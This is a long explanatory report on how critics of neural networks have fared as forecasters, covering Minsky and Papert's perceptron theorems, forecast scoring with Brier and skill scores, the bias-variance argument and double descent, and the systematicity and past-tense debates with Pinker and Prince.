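# How critics of neural networks have done as forecasters, from the perceptron to 2026

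## Who counts as a skeptic and how a prediction is scored

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks. Since the 1960s, some scientists have argued that such networks, or whichever kind was dominant at the time, could not gain some ability or would soon stop improving. Many of these critics made predictions, and a good number are now old enough to check. Checking them fairly requires a rule for who counts as a critic and a scoring method that gives little credit for predicting the obvious.

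### From the perceptron to the large language model

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Input units hold numbers that describe, for example, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie in between. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. All units do much the same arithmetic, so what a network can do depends mostly on its weights. These start at random values. During training, the program compares the network's output for an example with the desired output, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. After many rounds, the network may also answer correctly on examples it wasn't trained on. Most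 of the disputes are about how far this generalization extends.

Connectionism is the view that neural networks can explain and reproduce thinking. Its rival, symbolic AI, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. To form the English past tense, a symbolic program would store a rule (add "-ed") and a list of exceptions. A network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 stored neither. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds and made errors like "broked" along the way, much as children do. Two years later, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that it did badly on some new regular verbs. They took this as a sign that networks match patterns well but cannot master general rules.

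Neural networks have gone in and out of favor. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, which passed the image from a 400-pixel camera through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of such single-layer machines helped push neural networks out of mainstream AI, and by the 1980s textbooks no longer discussed them. Adding hidden layers removed those limits, but researchers had no good way to adjust weights several steps away from the output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to the error. Neural networks went on to read ZIP codes and bank checks but stayed marginal until 2012, when AlexNet, a many-layered network by Hinton and two students,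 far outperformed every other entry in the ImageNet image recognition competition. Deep learning, which uses such many-layered networks, has dominated AI since.

A large language model is a very large deep network. Its developers first train it to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Jeffrey Elman did the first step on a small scale in 1991, when he trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences built from a vocabulary of 23 words. The network learned to match verbs to their subjects across intervening clauses, even in sentences it had not been trained on.

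### Doubts about an approach and doubts about something smaller

In work published in 1998 and 2001, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Elman's networks could not carry their grammar over to sentences made of new words. He took this as evidence that connectionist models merely associate instances and cannot truly master abstract rules. Because his argument applies to every network of this kind, Marcus is a paradigm-level skeptic, someone who holds that a whole approach, and not just one system, lacks something needed for a stated ability. The definition requires a stated ability because nobody can check a critic's claim if it is only that networks are not really intelligent.

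An inside skeptic is a researcher who works with neural networks but believes that their dominant form, such as the large language model, cannot reach a stated ability. Yann LeCun, the obvious example, helped build the network that read bank checks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his opinion that large language models are a dead end.

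LeCun gave the reasons in a talk in Seoul in October 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no car yet drives itself everywhere. LeCun therefore expects the next breakthrough to come from "world models", systems that learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions.

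A neural network of any design that mastered abstract rules would refute Marcus's 2001 claim, but only a large language model can refute LeCun's. Anyone who groups both men as "AI skeptics" will blame each for the other's mistakes.

LeCun and Marcus also make predictions about firms and markets, which have little to do with what networks can do. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports that LeCun called Elon Musk's AI company a failure and warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, looks back on his August 2023 warnings that OpenAI would lose its lead, that price wars would follow and that profits would be hard to find. These predictions could all come true while the technology kept improving. A price war, for example, tends to require several firms with comparably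 good products.

In this report, doubting a company, a product or a date does not by itself make someone a skeptic. A person who expects the same kind of network to reach the same ability ten years later than its makers promise disagrees with them only about speed. Skeptics of an approach may also give dates, which makes their predictions much easier to score.

### Four forms of prediction

Predictions about the limits of AI come in four forms, and different events would refute each. The wordings in the table are invented.

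| Form | Example | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | "Progress will stall by the end of 2025" | The date passes without the event | The event happens in time |
| "Never", or undated | "No network will ever master grammar" | One clear counterexample | Nothing |
| Conditional | "No network will reason reliably without symbols" | The ability appears in a system that lacks the named ingredient | Nothing, though success only with the ingredient would support it |
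| No-earlier-than | "Not before 2030" | The event happens before that year | The year arrives without the event |

"No network will ever do this" is a universal statement, since it covers every network that anyone will ever build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that experience cannot verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counterexample falsifies it. The philosopher Karl Popper built much of his account of science on this asymmetry. Sixty years without a counterexample may make the claim more credible, but the next network could still overturn it.

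Enthusiasts have the reverse problem, because events can confirm an undated prediction but can never refute it. "Machines will do this some day" is an existential statement, like "unicorns exist", the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Failing to see the machine this year does not rule out its arrival later, just as failing to see a unicorn in one place does not rule out unicorns elsewhere.

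In practice, even a counterexample takes some judgment to interpret. Popper allowed that an observation may only appear to conflict with a theory, because of bias or error in measurement. With neural networks, an apparent counterexample can also come from memorization, since a deep network can memorize the correct answer to every item in a large dataset. The answer to a critic's test question may have been in the model's training data, so one right answer is weaker evidence than success on many new questions of the same type.

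Conditional predictions are also hard to score because it can be unclear what counts as the missing ingredient. Suppose a critic holds that no network will do long arithmetic reliably without symbols, and a language model then does it by writing and running a short program. The critic can fairly count this as confirmation, because the model and the program together form a neurosymbolic system, one that combines a neural network with explicit symbolic programs. Now suppose another model does the arithmetic unaided. The critic may reply that this network must have built a symbol processor out of its weights. That reply deserves consideration, since some connectionists believe the brain does exactly this. But a critic who is prepared to give both replies has made a claim that no result could refute. Popper wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and few critics or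 enthusiasts have done this.

A conditional claim can still clearly fail, and one did outside neural networks. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine could not handle ordinary language without stored knowledge about the world. To parse "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", for example, it would need the information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. According to Communications of the ACM, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM left such knowledge out and trained a statistical model on a large body of text, much of it from the company's own antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words.

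The roboticist Rodney Brooks has published a long list of no-earlier-than forecasts. These are easy to check, but they come true if nothing happens, and in any given year most imaginable breakthroughs do not happen.

### Five verdicts and three questions

Each prediction gets one of five verdicts as of December 2026. A prediction is a hit if its outcome happened as stated, and a miss if events contradicted it. It is mixed if some parts held and others failed, or if two fair readings of it lead to different verdicts. It is open if its date is still in the future, or if it has no date and no counterexample has turned up. It is not scorable if it is worded so that no observation could settle it.

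A "never" claim can become a miss or stay open, but it can't become a hit. A no-earlier-than forecast becomes a hit if its date passes without the predicted event. Two critics with the same opinion of neural networks could therefore end up with very different tallies only because one wrote "never" and the other wrote "not before 2025".

We therefore ask three questions about every prediction: was it dated, what happened, and how surprising would the outcome have been at the time? The third question is meant to identify correct predictions that were easy to make. Popper thought that a success should count for a theory only if the prediction was risky. His favorite example was Einstein's theory of relativity, which implied that light bends toward massive bodies. This was very improbable given the physics of the day, but Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 bore it out. By contrast, a critic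 who had said in 2010 that no computer would write a prizewinning novel by 2012 would have been right, but hardly anyone would have bet against that prediction.

### The Brier score and the skill score

A forecaster can be right most of the time just by predicting that a rare event won't happen. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued regular tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert saw a "serious fallacy" in treating "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally hard to predict (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

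Finley did have some skill, however. He predicted 28 of 51 tornado cases, while the same number of warnings issued at random would have caught about two, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research center. Yet his percentage of correct forecasts was lower than that of someone who knew nothing and always predicted no tornado. A critic who predicts that one AI breakthrough after another will not arrive is forecasting the same way as that person, so a high percentage of correct predictions does not show whether the critic knows more.

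Probabilities make a better comparison possible. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score that now bears his name, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* of each event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

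Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version counts the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, which doubles all these numbers.)

A low score may only mean that the events were easy to predict. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide on the site of the World Meteorological Organization, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill. The skill score deals with this by bringing in a reference forecast that needs no special insight:

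Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

A skill score compares a forecaster's accuracy with that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse.

Suppose a critic forecasts with certainty that none of ten events will happen, and one does. The critic's *p* was 0 each time, so nine of the squared errors are 0 and one is 1, giving a Brier score of 0.10. A second forecaster, who knows nothing about the individual events, gives each a 10% chance of happening. Nine of this forecaster's squared errors are 0.01 and one is 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Measured against the second forecaster, the critic's skill score is 1 − 0.10/0.09, or about −0.11, which is negative because the critic had the worse Brier score despite being right about nine of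 the ten events.

The same comparison holds for numbers other than ten. If a share *e* of the events happens, a critic who gives every event a probability of zero scores *e*. A forecaster who states the base rate scores *e*(1 − *e*), which is smaller whenever *e* is above zero.

The skill score depends on the choice of reference, which is a weakness when the subject is AI. In the example, the second forecaster happened to choose the true base rate, which nobody knows in advance. If this forecaster had said 80%, the reference score would have been 0.10 and the critic's skill exactly zero. At 70%, the reference score would have been 0.13 and the critic's skill 0.23. Meteorologists can take their base rates from long records of past weather, but AI forecasters have no agreed list of past breakthroughs that did or did not arrive on time.

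Skill scores are also unstable when the sample is small, according to the WMO guide. If the tenth event had also not happened, the critic's skill score would have been a perfect 1 instead of −0.11. Few critics have made enough checkable predictions to avoid swings that large.

Critics also seldom state probabilities. "It will not happen" may mean certainty, or, from someone writing for a newspaper, four chances in five. Brier criticized forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them, and wrote that such a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself". But a grader who treats every flat statement as a certainty can miss real knowledge. Finley's tornado forecasts, scored as certainties against the base rate, have a skill score of about −0.90. If each "tornado" is replaced with a 28% chance of one and each "no tornado" with a chance of just under 1%, the frequencies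 in his own record, the score rises to about +0.14. For most critics of neural networks, a Brier score would therefore rest on probabilities that the grader had made up. It is more honest to give a verdict and a judgment of how surprising the outcome was.

### How the collection itself misleads

Every collection of predictions about AI is a biased sample, a problem past studies of AI forecasts have also faced, and no scoring rule can correct it. The first reason is that a failed prediction becomes famous when a later success makes it look foolish, while a sound doubt about a method that faded tends to be forgotten along with it. For example, "artificial life", the attempt to evolve self-reproducing programs inside computers, caused great excitement in the early 1990s and then fizzled as a discipline. Presumably some people predicted this at the time, but nobody collects their remarks. This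 bias makes skeptics look worse than they were.

Critics' own choices, by contrast, bias the record in their favor. A critic looking for a question that a model gets wrong can try fifty and publish only the three it fails. Retrospectives are selective too. The warnings that Marcus recalled in November 2026 were ones he judged to have come true. This is normal for anyone defending a position, including enthusiasts, but an author's list of successes is not a fair sample of that author's forecasts.

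A prediction's score also depends on how the grader interprets it. Marcus (2023), in *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM*, wrote that language models still do not truly understand multiplication, "no matter how much data you train them on". As a claim about true understanding, this cannot be scored. But the essay also offers a stricter standard, under which 47323 × 19223 is 909690029 and a close answer gets no partial credit. By that standard, the claim is about exact answers, and a network that multiplied large numbers without error would refute it. The word "still" also allows a third reading, that the sentence describes the models of 2023 and is not a forecast. The text gives some support to all three readings, and a grader in 2026 already knows what later models can do, so the choice among them cannot be blind. Quoting the exact words at least lets readers see the choice and disagree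 with it.

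## Mathematical limits: the perceptron critique and its successors

In the best-known early critique of neural networks, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron cannot recognize certain simple properties of a picture unless it becomes impractically large. They also guessed that adding layers would not help much. The proofs still hold but the guess was wrong, so the two should be judged separately.

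### Rosenblatt's machine and the claims of 1958

A perceptron makes a yes-or-no decision about a picture. First, each detector in a fixed set takes some of the pixels as input and outputs a 1 or a 0. Then an output unit adds up the weighted results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. If the output is wrongly "no", training raises the weights of the detectors that output a 1, and if it is wrongly "yes", training lowers them. Rosenblatt usually wired the detectors to the pixels at random. He used probability theory rather than symbolic logic because he wanted to analyze systems whose general organization is known but whose exact wiring is not.

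The training procedure is guaranteed to find weights that classify all the examples correctly, if such weights exist. The guarantee does not establish whether they exist, and Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on that question.

The press had been less cautious. In July 1958 The New York Times covered a demonstration by the US Navy, which was funding the research. A computer simulating a perceptron learned, after about fifty trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The newspaper reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, make copies of itself and be aware of its existence. Later models would recognize people and translate speech instantly. Neural networks now do both, though the predictions were undated.

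By 1969 perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) called the results generally disappointing. The machines did well on very simple problems and much worse as the tasks got harder, and making them bigger usually didn't help. Minsky and Papert dismissed most of the writing on the subject as scientifically worthless, but they thought the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims had, on balance, been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

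### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit has weights α and β and outputs 1 whenever α*x*₁ + β*x*₂ is greater than a threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | α > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | β > θ |
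| 1 | 1 | 0 | α + β ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so α + β > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, and training cannot find any.

Two hidden units solve the problem. Let *h*₁ be 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, and let *h*₂ be 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5. The output is 1 when *h*₁ − *h*₂ > 0.5. If one input is on, only *h*₁ is on and the output is 1. If both inputs are on, *h*₂ cancels *h*₁ and the output is 0.

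A perceptron as *Perceptrons* defines it can easily compute exclusive-or, although popular accounts of the book often stop at that example. It only needs one detector that is on when both inputs are 1, which allows the weighted vote *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ > 0. Minsky and Papert wanted to know how many pixels a single detector must cover when the property is harder.

### Parity, connectedness and the order of a predicate

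A predicate is a property that a picture either has or lacks. Its order is the smallest number *k* such that a weighted vote of detectors, each depending on at most *k* pixels, always gives the right answer. Exclusive-or has order 2. Convexity has an order of at most 3, which is surprisingly low for a property of the whole figure. A figure is not convex if it contains two points but not their midpoint, so a perceptron can use one detector for each pair of points and their midpoint, and classify the figure as convex if no detector detects a violation.

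Parity, the question of whether the number of black pixels is odd, has the highest order a predicate can have, equal to the number of pixels in the picture. Because parity depends only on how many pixels are black, Minsky and Papert could average the weights over every rearrangement of the pixels without changing any answer. After averaging, the total is a polynomial in the number of black pixels, and its degree is no higher than the number of pixels the largest detector covers. But the total has to be above the threshold for one black pixel, not above it for two, above it again for three, and so on. A polynomial that switches sides once for every pixel must have a degree at least equal to the number of pixels. With the 400-pixel camera of Rosenblatt's Mark I, at least one detector would have to depend on all 400.

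Minsky and Papert also showed that parity requires prohibitively many detectors. If each detector only checks whether every pixel in some set is black, there must be a detector for every possible set, which means more than a million for 20 pixels. The weights grow exponentially too. To keep the totals for odd and even counts two units apart, the average weight of the detectors that cover *m* pixels must be larger than 2ᵐ in size.

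The order of connectedness, the question of whether a figure is all in one piece, grows without limit as the picture gets larger. Minsky and Papert illustrated this with a long figure in two pieces, viewed by detectors that each cover only a small region. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. Detectors near one end respond only to the change at that end. Each change alone must raise the total enough to turn a "no" into a "yes", so both together raise it even further and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes". This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two ends of the figure as the two inputs.

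A perceptron that recognizes connectedness in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points. But perceptrons can detect connectedness if the image is guaranteed to have no holes. Doroudi's *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* points to this lesser-known result in the book, which surprised Minsky and Papert.

The theorems count as a hit because, unlike other "never" claims, they come with proofs. They were also far from obvious. Papert (1988) recalls in *One AI or Many?* that even after many years of work on perceptrons before their joint project, he and Minsky sometimes took years to find out whether an intuition about the machines was true.

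### The judgment that more layers would be "sterile"

The last chapter of *Perceptrons* discusses networks with many layers, in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. Minsky and Papert list the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity and its learning theorem, and see no reason to expect these to carry over to a many-layered version. They say that researchers should explain or refute their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They add that someone may discover a powerful convergence theorem.

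Minsky and Papert had considered at least one network with a single hidden layer, the Gamba perceptron, whose detectors they defined as threshold units connected to every pixel. In the last chapter of *Perceptrons*, they wrote that almost nothing was known about its abilities and that they believed it could do little more than a low-order perceptron.

Parity is a counterexample. A network can compute it for *n* pixels with *n* hidden units, where the *k*th unit turns on if at least *k* pixels are black. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on, which gives 1 if the number of black pixels is odd and 0 if it is even. Twenty pixels need twenty hidden units, all with small weights, instead of a million detectors. So one extra layer can make a predicate of the highest possible order easy to compute, although whether training will find the right weights is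 a separate question.

Backpropagation found useful weights for many tasks, and many-layered networks became the most productive line of research in AI, so the "sterile" judgment counts as a miss. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", which seems harsh because Minsky and Papert asked for the judgment to be tested. They were right that the perceptron's guarantee would not simply carry over, since backpropagation can settle on weights that do not solve the problem even when better ones exist. In practice this has mattered much less than they expected.

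Minsky and Papert guessed at more than they had proved, and this was visible at the time. In a 1970 review, H. D. Block objected that *Perceptrons* dealt with a severely limited class of machines.

### The 1988 edition and the question of scale

By 1988, when Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue, backpropagation had already trained networks with hidden layers, but they weren't persuaded. Papert explained why in an essay that year, using a network he calls Exor. It had learned exclusive-or, which a single layer cannot do, but it needed 2,232 training cycles, each showing it one of the four possible input patterns. Learning to detect when only the first input is on, or when only the second is on, is much easier than learning the combined task. Papert took this as a mild case of a general problem. He and Minsky had proved in *Perceptrons* that combining two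 easy tasks can produce one that is harder by an arbitrarily large factor.

Papert also denied that better computers explained the revival. The influential new demonstrations all ran on small machines and, in his view, could easily have been done in 1970. He called them "toy-sized problems" and said no theory showed that performance would hold up on problems of realistic size, so the whole structure of recent connectionist theory might rest "on quicksand". He complained that connectionists had not read *Perceptrons* as a warning that networks "scale very badly".

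Another small network from that period shows why the worry was reasonable. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained it to recognize whether a row of six inputs was symmetric about its middle, and it succeeded with weights in the ratio 1:2:4. Extending the same solution to 100 inputs would make the largest weight 2⁴⁹ times the smallest, or about 560 trillion times.

Papert was right in 1988 that no theory guaranteed success at scale, but the warning that networks scale badly was wrong as a forecast. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as the models, their training data and computing power grew, and some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

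The mathematics did identify some tasks that are hard for neural networks. One is learning from examples to compute the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the signal that gradient-based training relies on shrinks exponentially as the number of relevant inputs grows. In their experiments, training made no progress with 30 inputs. But parity is unusual in that changing any one relevant input always reverses the answer. In photographs and sentences, partial evidence usually helps, so a network can improve gradually. The theorems of 1969 were about giving the right answer for every possible figure, and most useful tasks require much less.

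### Did the book stop the research?

If *Perceptrons* caused researchers to abandon neural networks, the slow progress that followed is poor evidence that its forecast was right, because a forecast that persuades people to stop trying can make itself come true for a while.

Some evidence does point to the book. Papert admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and says it was partly motivated by a belief that misleading applications of networks were wasting money and effort. He also writes that readers took the book as proof that the neural network approach was dead, though it showed much less, and that the book misleadingly suggested one-layer machines were central to connectionism.

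The timing suggests that the decline had causes besides the book. The disappointing results came before it, and Minsky and Papert had already published their main theorems on parity and connectedness in 1967. In the 1988 prologue, they maintained that progress had nearly halted before 1969 for lack of adequate theory. That account obviously served their interests, but the reports of failed experiments at least partly support it. Meanwhile, symbolic AI researchers were building their own laboratories and winning military research money. Their leaders had reason to treat a narrow result about one-layer machines as a general one, and they had the standing to make that interpretation official. Rosenblatt, the most prominent person who might have disputed it, died in 1971.

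Some work continued. Communications of the ACM recounts that pattern recognition, long a largely separate research community with much of its work in engineering schools, carried on outside what computer scientists called AI. The decline was probably under way before the book appeared, but the book gave a respectable reason for it and made it harder to reverse. Bottou (2017), in his *Foreword* to a reissue of the 1988 edition, came to see the whole dispute as "the wrong question". He thought it more useful to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that neural network researchers were missing, and probably still are.

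In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They expected little from a perceptron whose detectors had been chosen without a particular task in mind. Two decades later, statisticians reached much the same conclusion in a different way.

### Bias, variance and double descent

In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat published *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. By then researchers knew that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function. Geman and his colleagues asked how many examples it would need. Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a new random sample of examples, and comparing its answers to one question. On average over the samples,

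expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the network's average answer and the best possible answer. Variance is how much its answers vary from one training sample to the next, and noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove. A small, rigid network has high bias because it cannot represent the right pattern. A large, flexible one has low bias but also fits accidents of its training sample, which raises the variance.

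More data reduces the variance, but Geman and his colleagues thought a highly flexible network would need an impractical number of examples for hard problems such as recognizing objects in any position. Designers would instead have to build in the important properties, such as the fact that a handwritten 7 is still a 7 when it moves slightly to the left. They concluded that the feedforward networks of the day, in which signals travel only from input to output, were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning". Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, bet in 1995 that people would soon stop using networks like those of the time.

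The usual lesson was that as a network grows, its test error, the error on new examples, falls at first and then rises as the network starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that test error can then fall a second time, which they named double descent. The error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit every training example, then falls as the model gets larger still, often below its earlier minimum. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found double descent in deep networks for image recognition and translation. They also found that near the peak, extra training data could make a model worse.

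A small example helps explain the second descent. Suppose a model has two weights and must satisfy only *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. The weights (100, −98) fit perfectly, but slightly different inputs could produce wildly different outputs. The weights (1, 1) fit just as well, and their outputs change much less. Training by small corrections from (0, 0) changes both weights equally, so it ends at (1, 1). A model that can barely fit its data has essentially one solution, however extreme, while a much larger model has many, and training tends to reach one of the less extreme ones.

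Double descent contradicts the assumption that variance must keep rising with size, but not the equation itself, which is an algebraic identity. Brady Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance in 2018 and found that both could fall as networks became wider.

A defender of the 1992 argument can reply that a preference for tame solutions is a kind of prior structure, supplied by the training method instead of the designer. AlexNet also had structure supplied by its designers, since its layers applied the same small filters all over the image. A direct test came in 2020, when Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google built an image classifier with very little knowledge of images in its design. With about 1.3 million training images, it did worse than comparable networks that had the filters. After training on 300 million, it matched or beat them. The bias-variance argument implies this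 trade-off between built-in structure and data. Geman and his colleagues underestimated how much data would become available, and how much computing power to process it.

Their conclusion has held up only in part. It fairly described the networks of 1992, and built-in structure did help for a long time. But they had difficult perception problems in mind, and much larger feedforward networks with less built-in knowledge of the task later solved many of them.

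### A pattern to test

In both cases the mathematics was correct for the systems it covered, but the forecasts that applied it more widely failed. Minsky and Papert extended their conclusions from perceptrons with limited detectors to networks of many layers. Geman and his colleagues used a correct equation to support a judgment about how much data would be practical. Neither extension was proved, though the related proofs could make both seem more credible.

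Two cases are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern is general, other skeptics should also tend to be right about the systems they studied and wrong about larger or differently trained ones. Arguments that start from human abilities instead of theorems, such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's from 1988, provide a separate test.

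## Arguments from human language and thought

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), called this property systematicity and argued that connectionism cannot explain it. A tourist with a phrase book might know one of the two sentences and not the other, because a tourist can learn any entry without the rest. Native speakers don't have gaps like that. The argument has five steps:

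1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. This needs an explanation, and the only one on offer is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged by the same rules.
3. The units of a connectionist network have no parts. A unit that stands for "John loves the girl" has no structural relation to one that stands for "the girl loves John", so a network can contain either without the other.
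4. Someone could choose to build only networks that contain both. But a theory of mind has to say what mechanism makes every mind systematic, and connectionism supplies none.
5. A network could be wired to work as a symbol processor, which would supply the mechanism. The symbolic theory would then explain the thinking, and the network would only explain how the brain carries it out.

Connectionism therefore either fails as a theory of the mind or merely describes the hardware of a symbolic one.

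Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity because connectionists had rejected an older argument based on people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that this ability soon fails on sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity needs only short sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn were even "prepared to bet" that systematicity holds for animals, so that no creature could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle without also being able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger than the square.

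The third step is the most disputed. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure inside networks. Several researchers later built networks that supposedly met the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several of these and finds it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

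It was unclear because the fifth step lets the critic answer every success by saying that a systematic network must have implemented a symbolic system. The later article *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma in which a network either fails or implements such a system. As with the earlier example of arithmetic without symbols, no behavior of a network could refute the argument. Researchers could look inside the network instead, but they would first have to agree on what an implemented symbol looks like.

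The dilemma also leaves out a possibility that Pinker and Prince raised in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). They wrote that networks might implement the familiar symbolic theories, replace them altogether, or contain symbols of a kind that nobody would have proposed without studying networks, in which case both sides would have learned something.

### What Pinker and Prince found wrong with one network

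Pinker and Prince closely examined one network, which Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) had offered in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* as an alternative to the view that children learn a rule. Though famous, it was similar to the perceptrons of the 1960s, with one layer of adjustable weights and Rosenblatt's training procedure.

Rumelhart and McClelland's network needed an input of fixed size, but words vary in length, so they represented each word by the set of three-sound sequences it contains. This discards information. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same five sequences (counting word edges as sounds), so the network could not distinguish them. But "slit" and "silt" have no sequence in common, so the network treated them as unrelated.

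Pinker and Prince listed eight faults. They estimated that the network ranked the correct past tense highest for only about 67% of verbs. It produced blends like "ated", which children rarely do, and gave regular verbs irregular forms, such as "pang" for "ping", though people tend to make irregular verbs regular instead. It could also learn patterns that exist in no human language, such as reversing every word. It went through a childlike stage of producing forms like "bringed" only because its makers had trained it on mostly irregular verbs and then added many regular ones, whereas children hear a steady mixture of the two.

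Some of these faults came from the three-sound encoding, which a designer could change. Pinker and Prince blamed many others on the connectionist architecture itself, especially its lack of variables. The rule "add -ed to the verb" applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, while a network of this type responds to the sounds.

How far Pinker and Prince meant their criticism of neural networks to generalize was disputed immediately. In a reply posted online, Stevan Harnad (1988) quoted them as saying that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past tense rule "in principle". Harnad had reread their paper and still found it ambiguous. But he also quoted a passage in which they treated the networks' failings as problems and denied that these ruled out interesting network models of language. They did firmly conclude that people do not learn the past tense the way Rumelhart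 and McClelland's network did.

### The retest of 2018

Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, gave the task to a network of the type then used for machine translation. It reads a verb one sound at a time and produces the past tense the same way, so it needs no special encoding and can handle words of any length. It started with no knowledge of phonology. They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, training the network on 80% and holding back 10% for the final test. For comparison, they ran a program that learns explicit rules of the sort Pinker and Prince favored.

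| Correct past tenses | All new verbs | New regular verbs | New irregular verbs | Irregular verbs seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.1% | 98.9% | 28.6% | 97.6% |
| Rule learner | 94.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 28.6% is less bad than it looks, because nobody can know that an unfamiliar verb has an irregular past tense. The network's errors on these verbs were all regular forms like "throwed", as a person's would be. Its advantage was on the irregular verbs in its training data, which the rule learner never got right. It also no longer produced blends like "ated". Its few errors on regular verbs were stranger, such as "thun" for "thinned" and "drooled" for "drawled", which someone who simply adds "-ed" to any verb would not produce.

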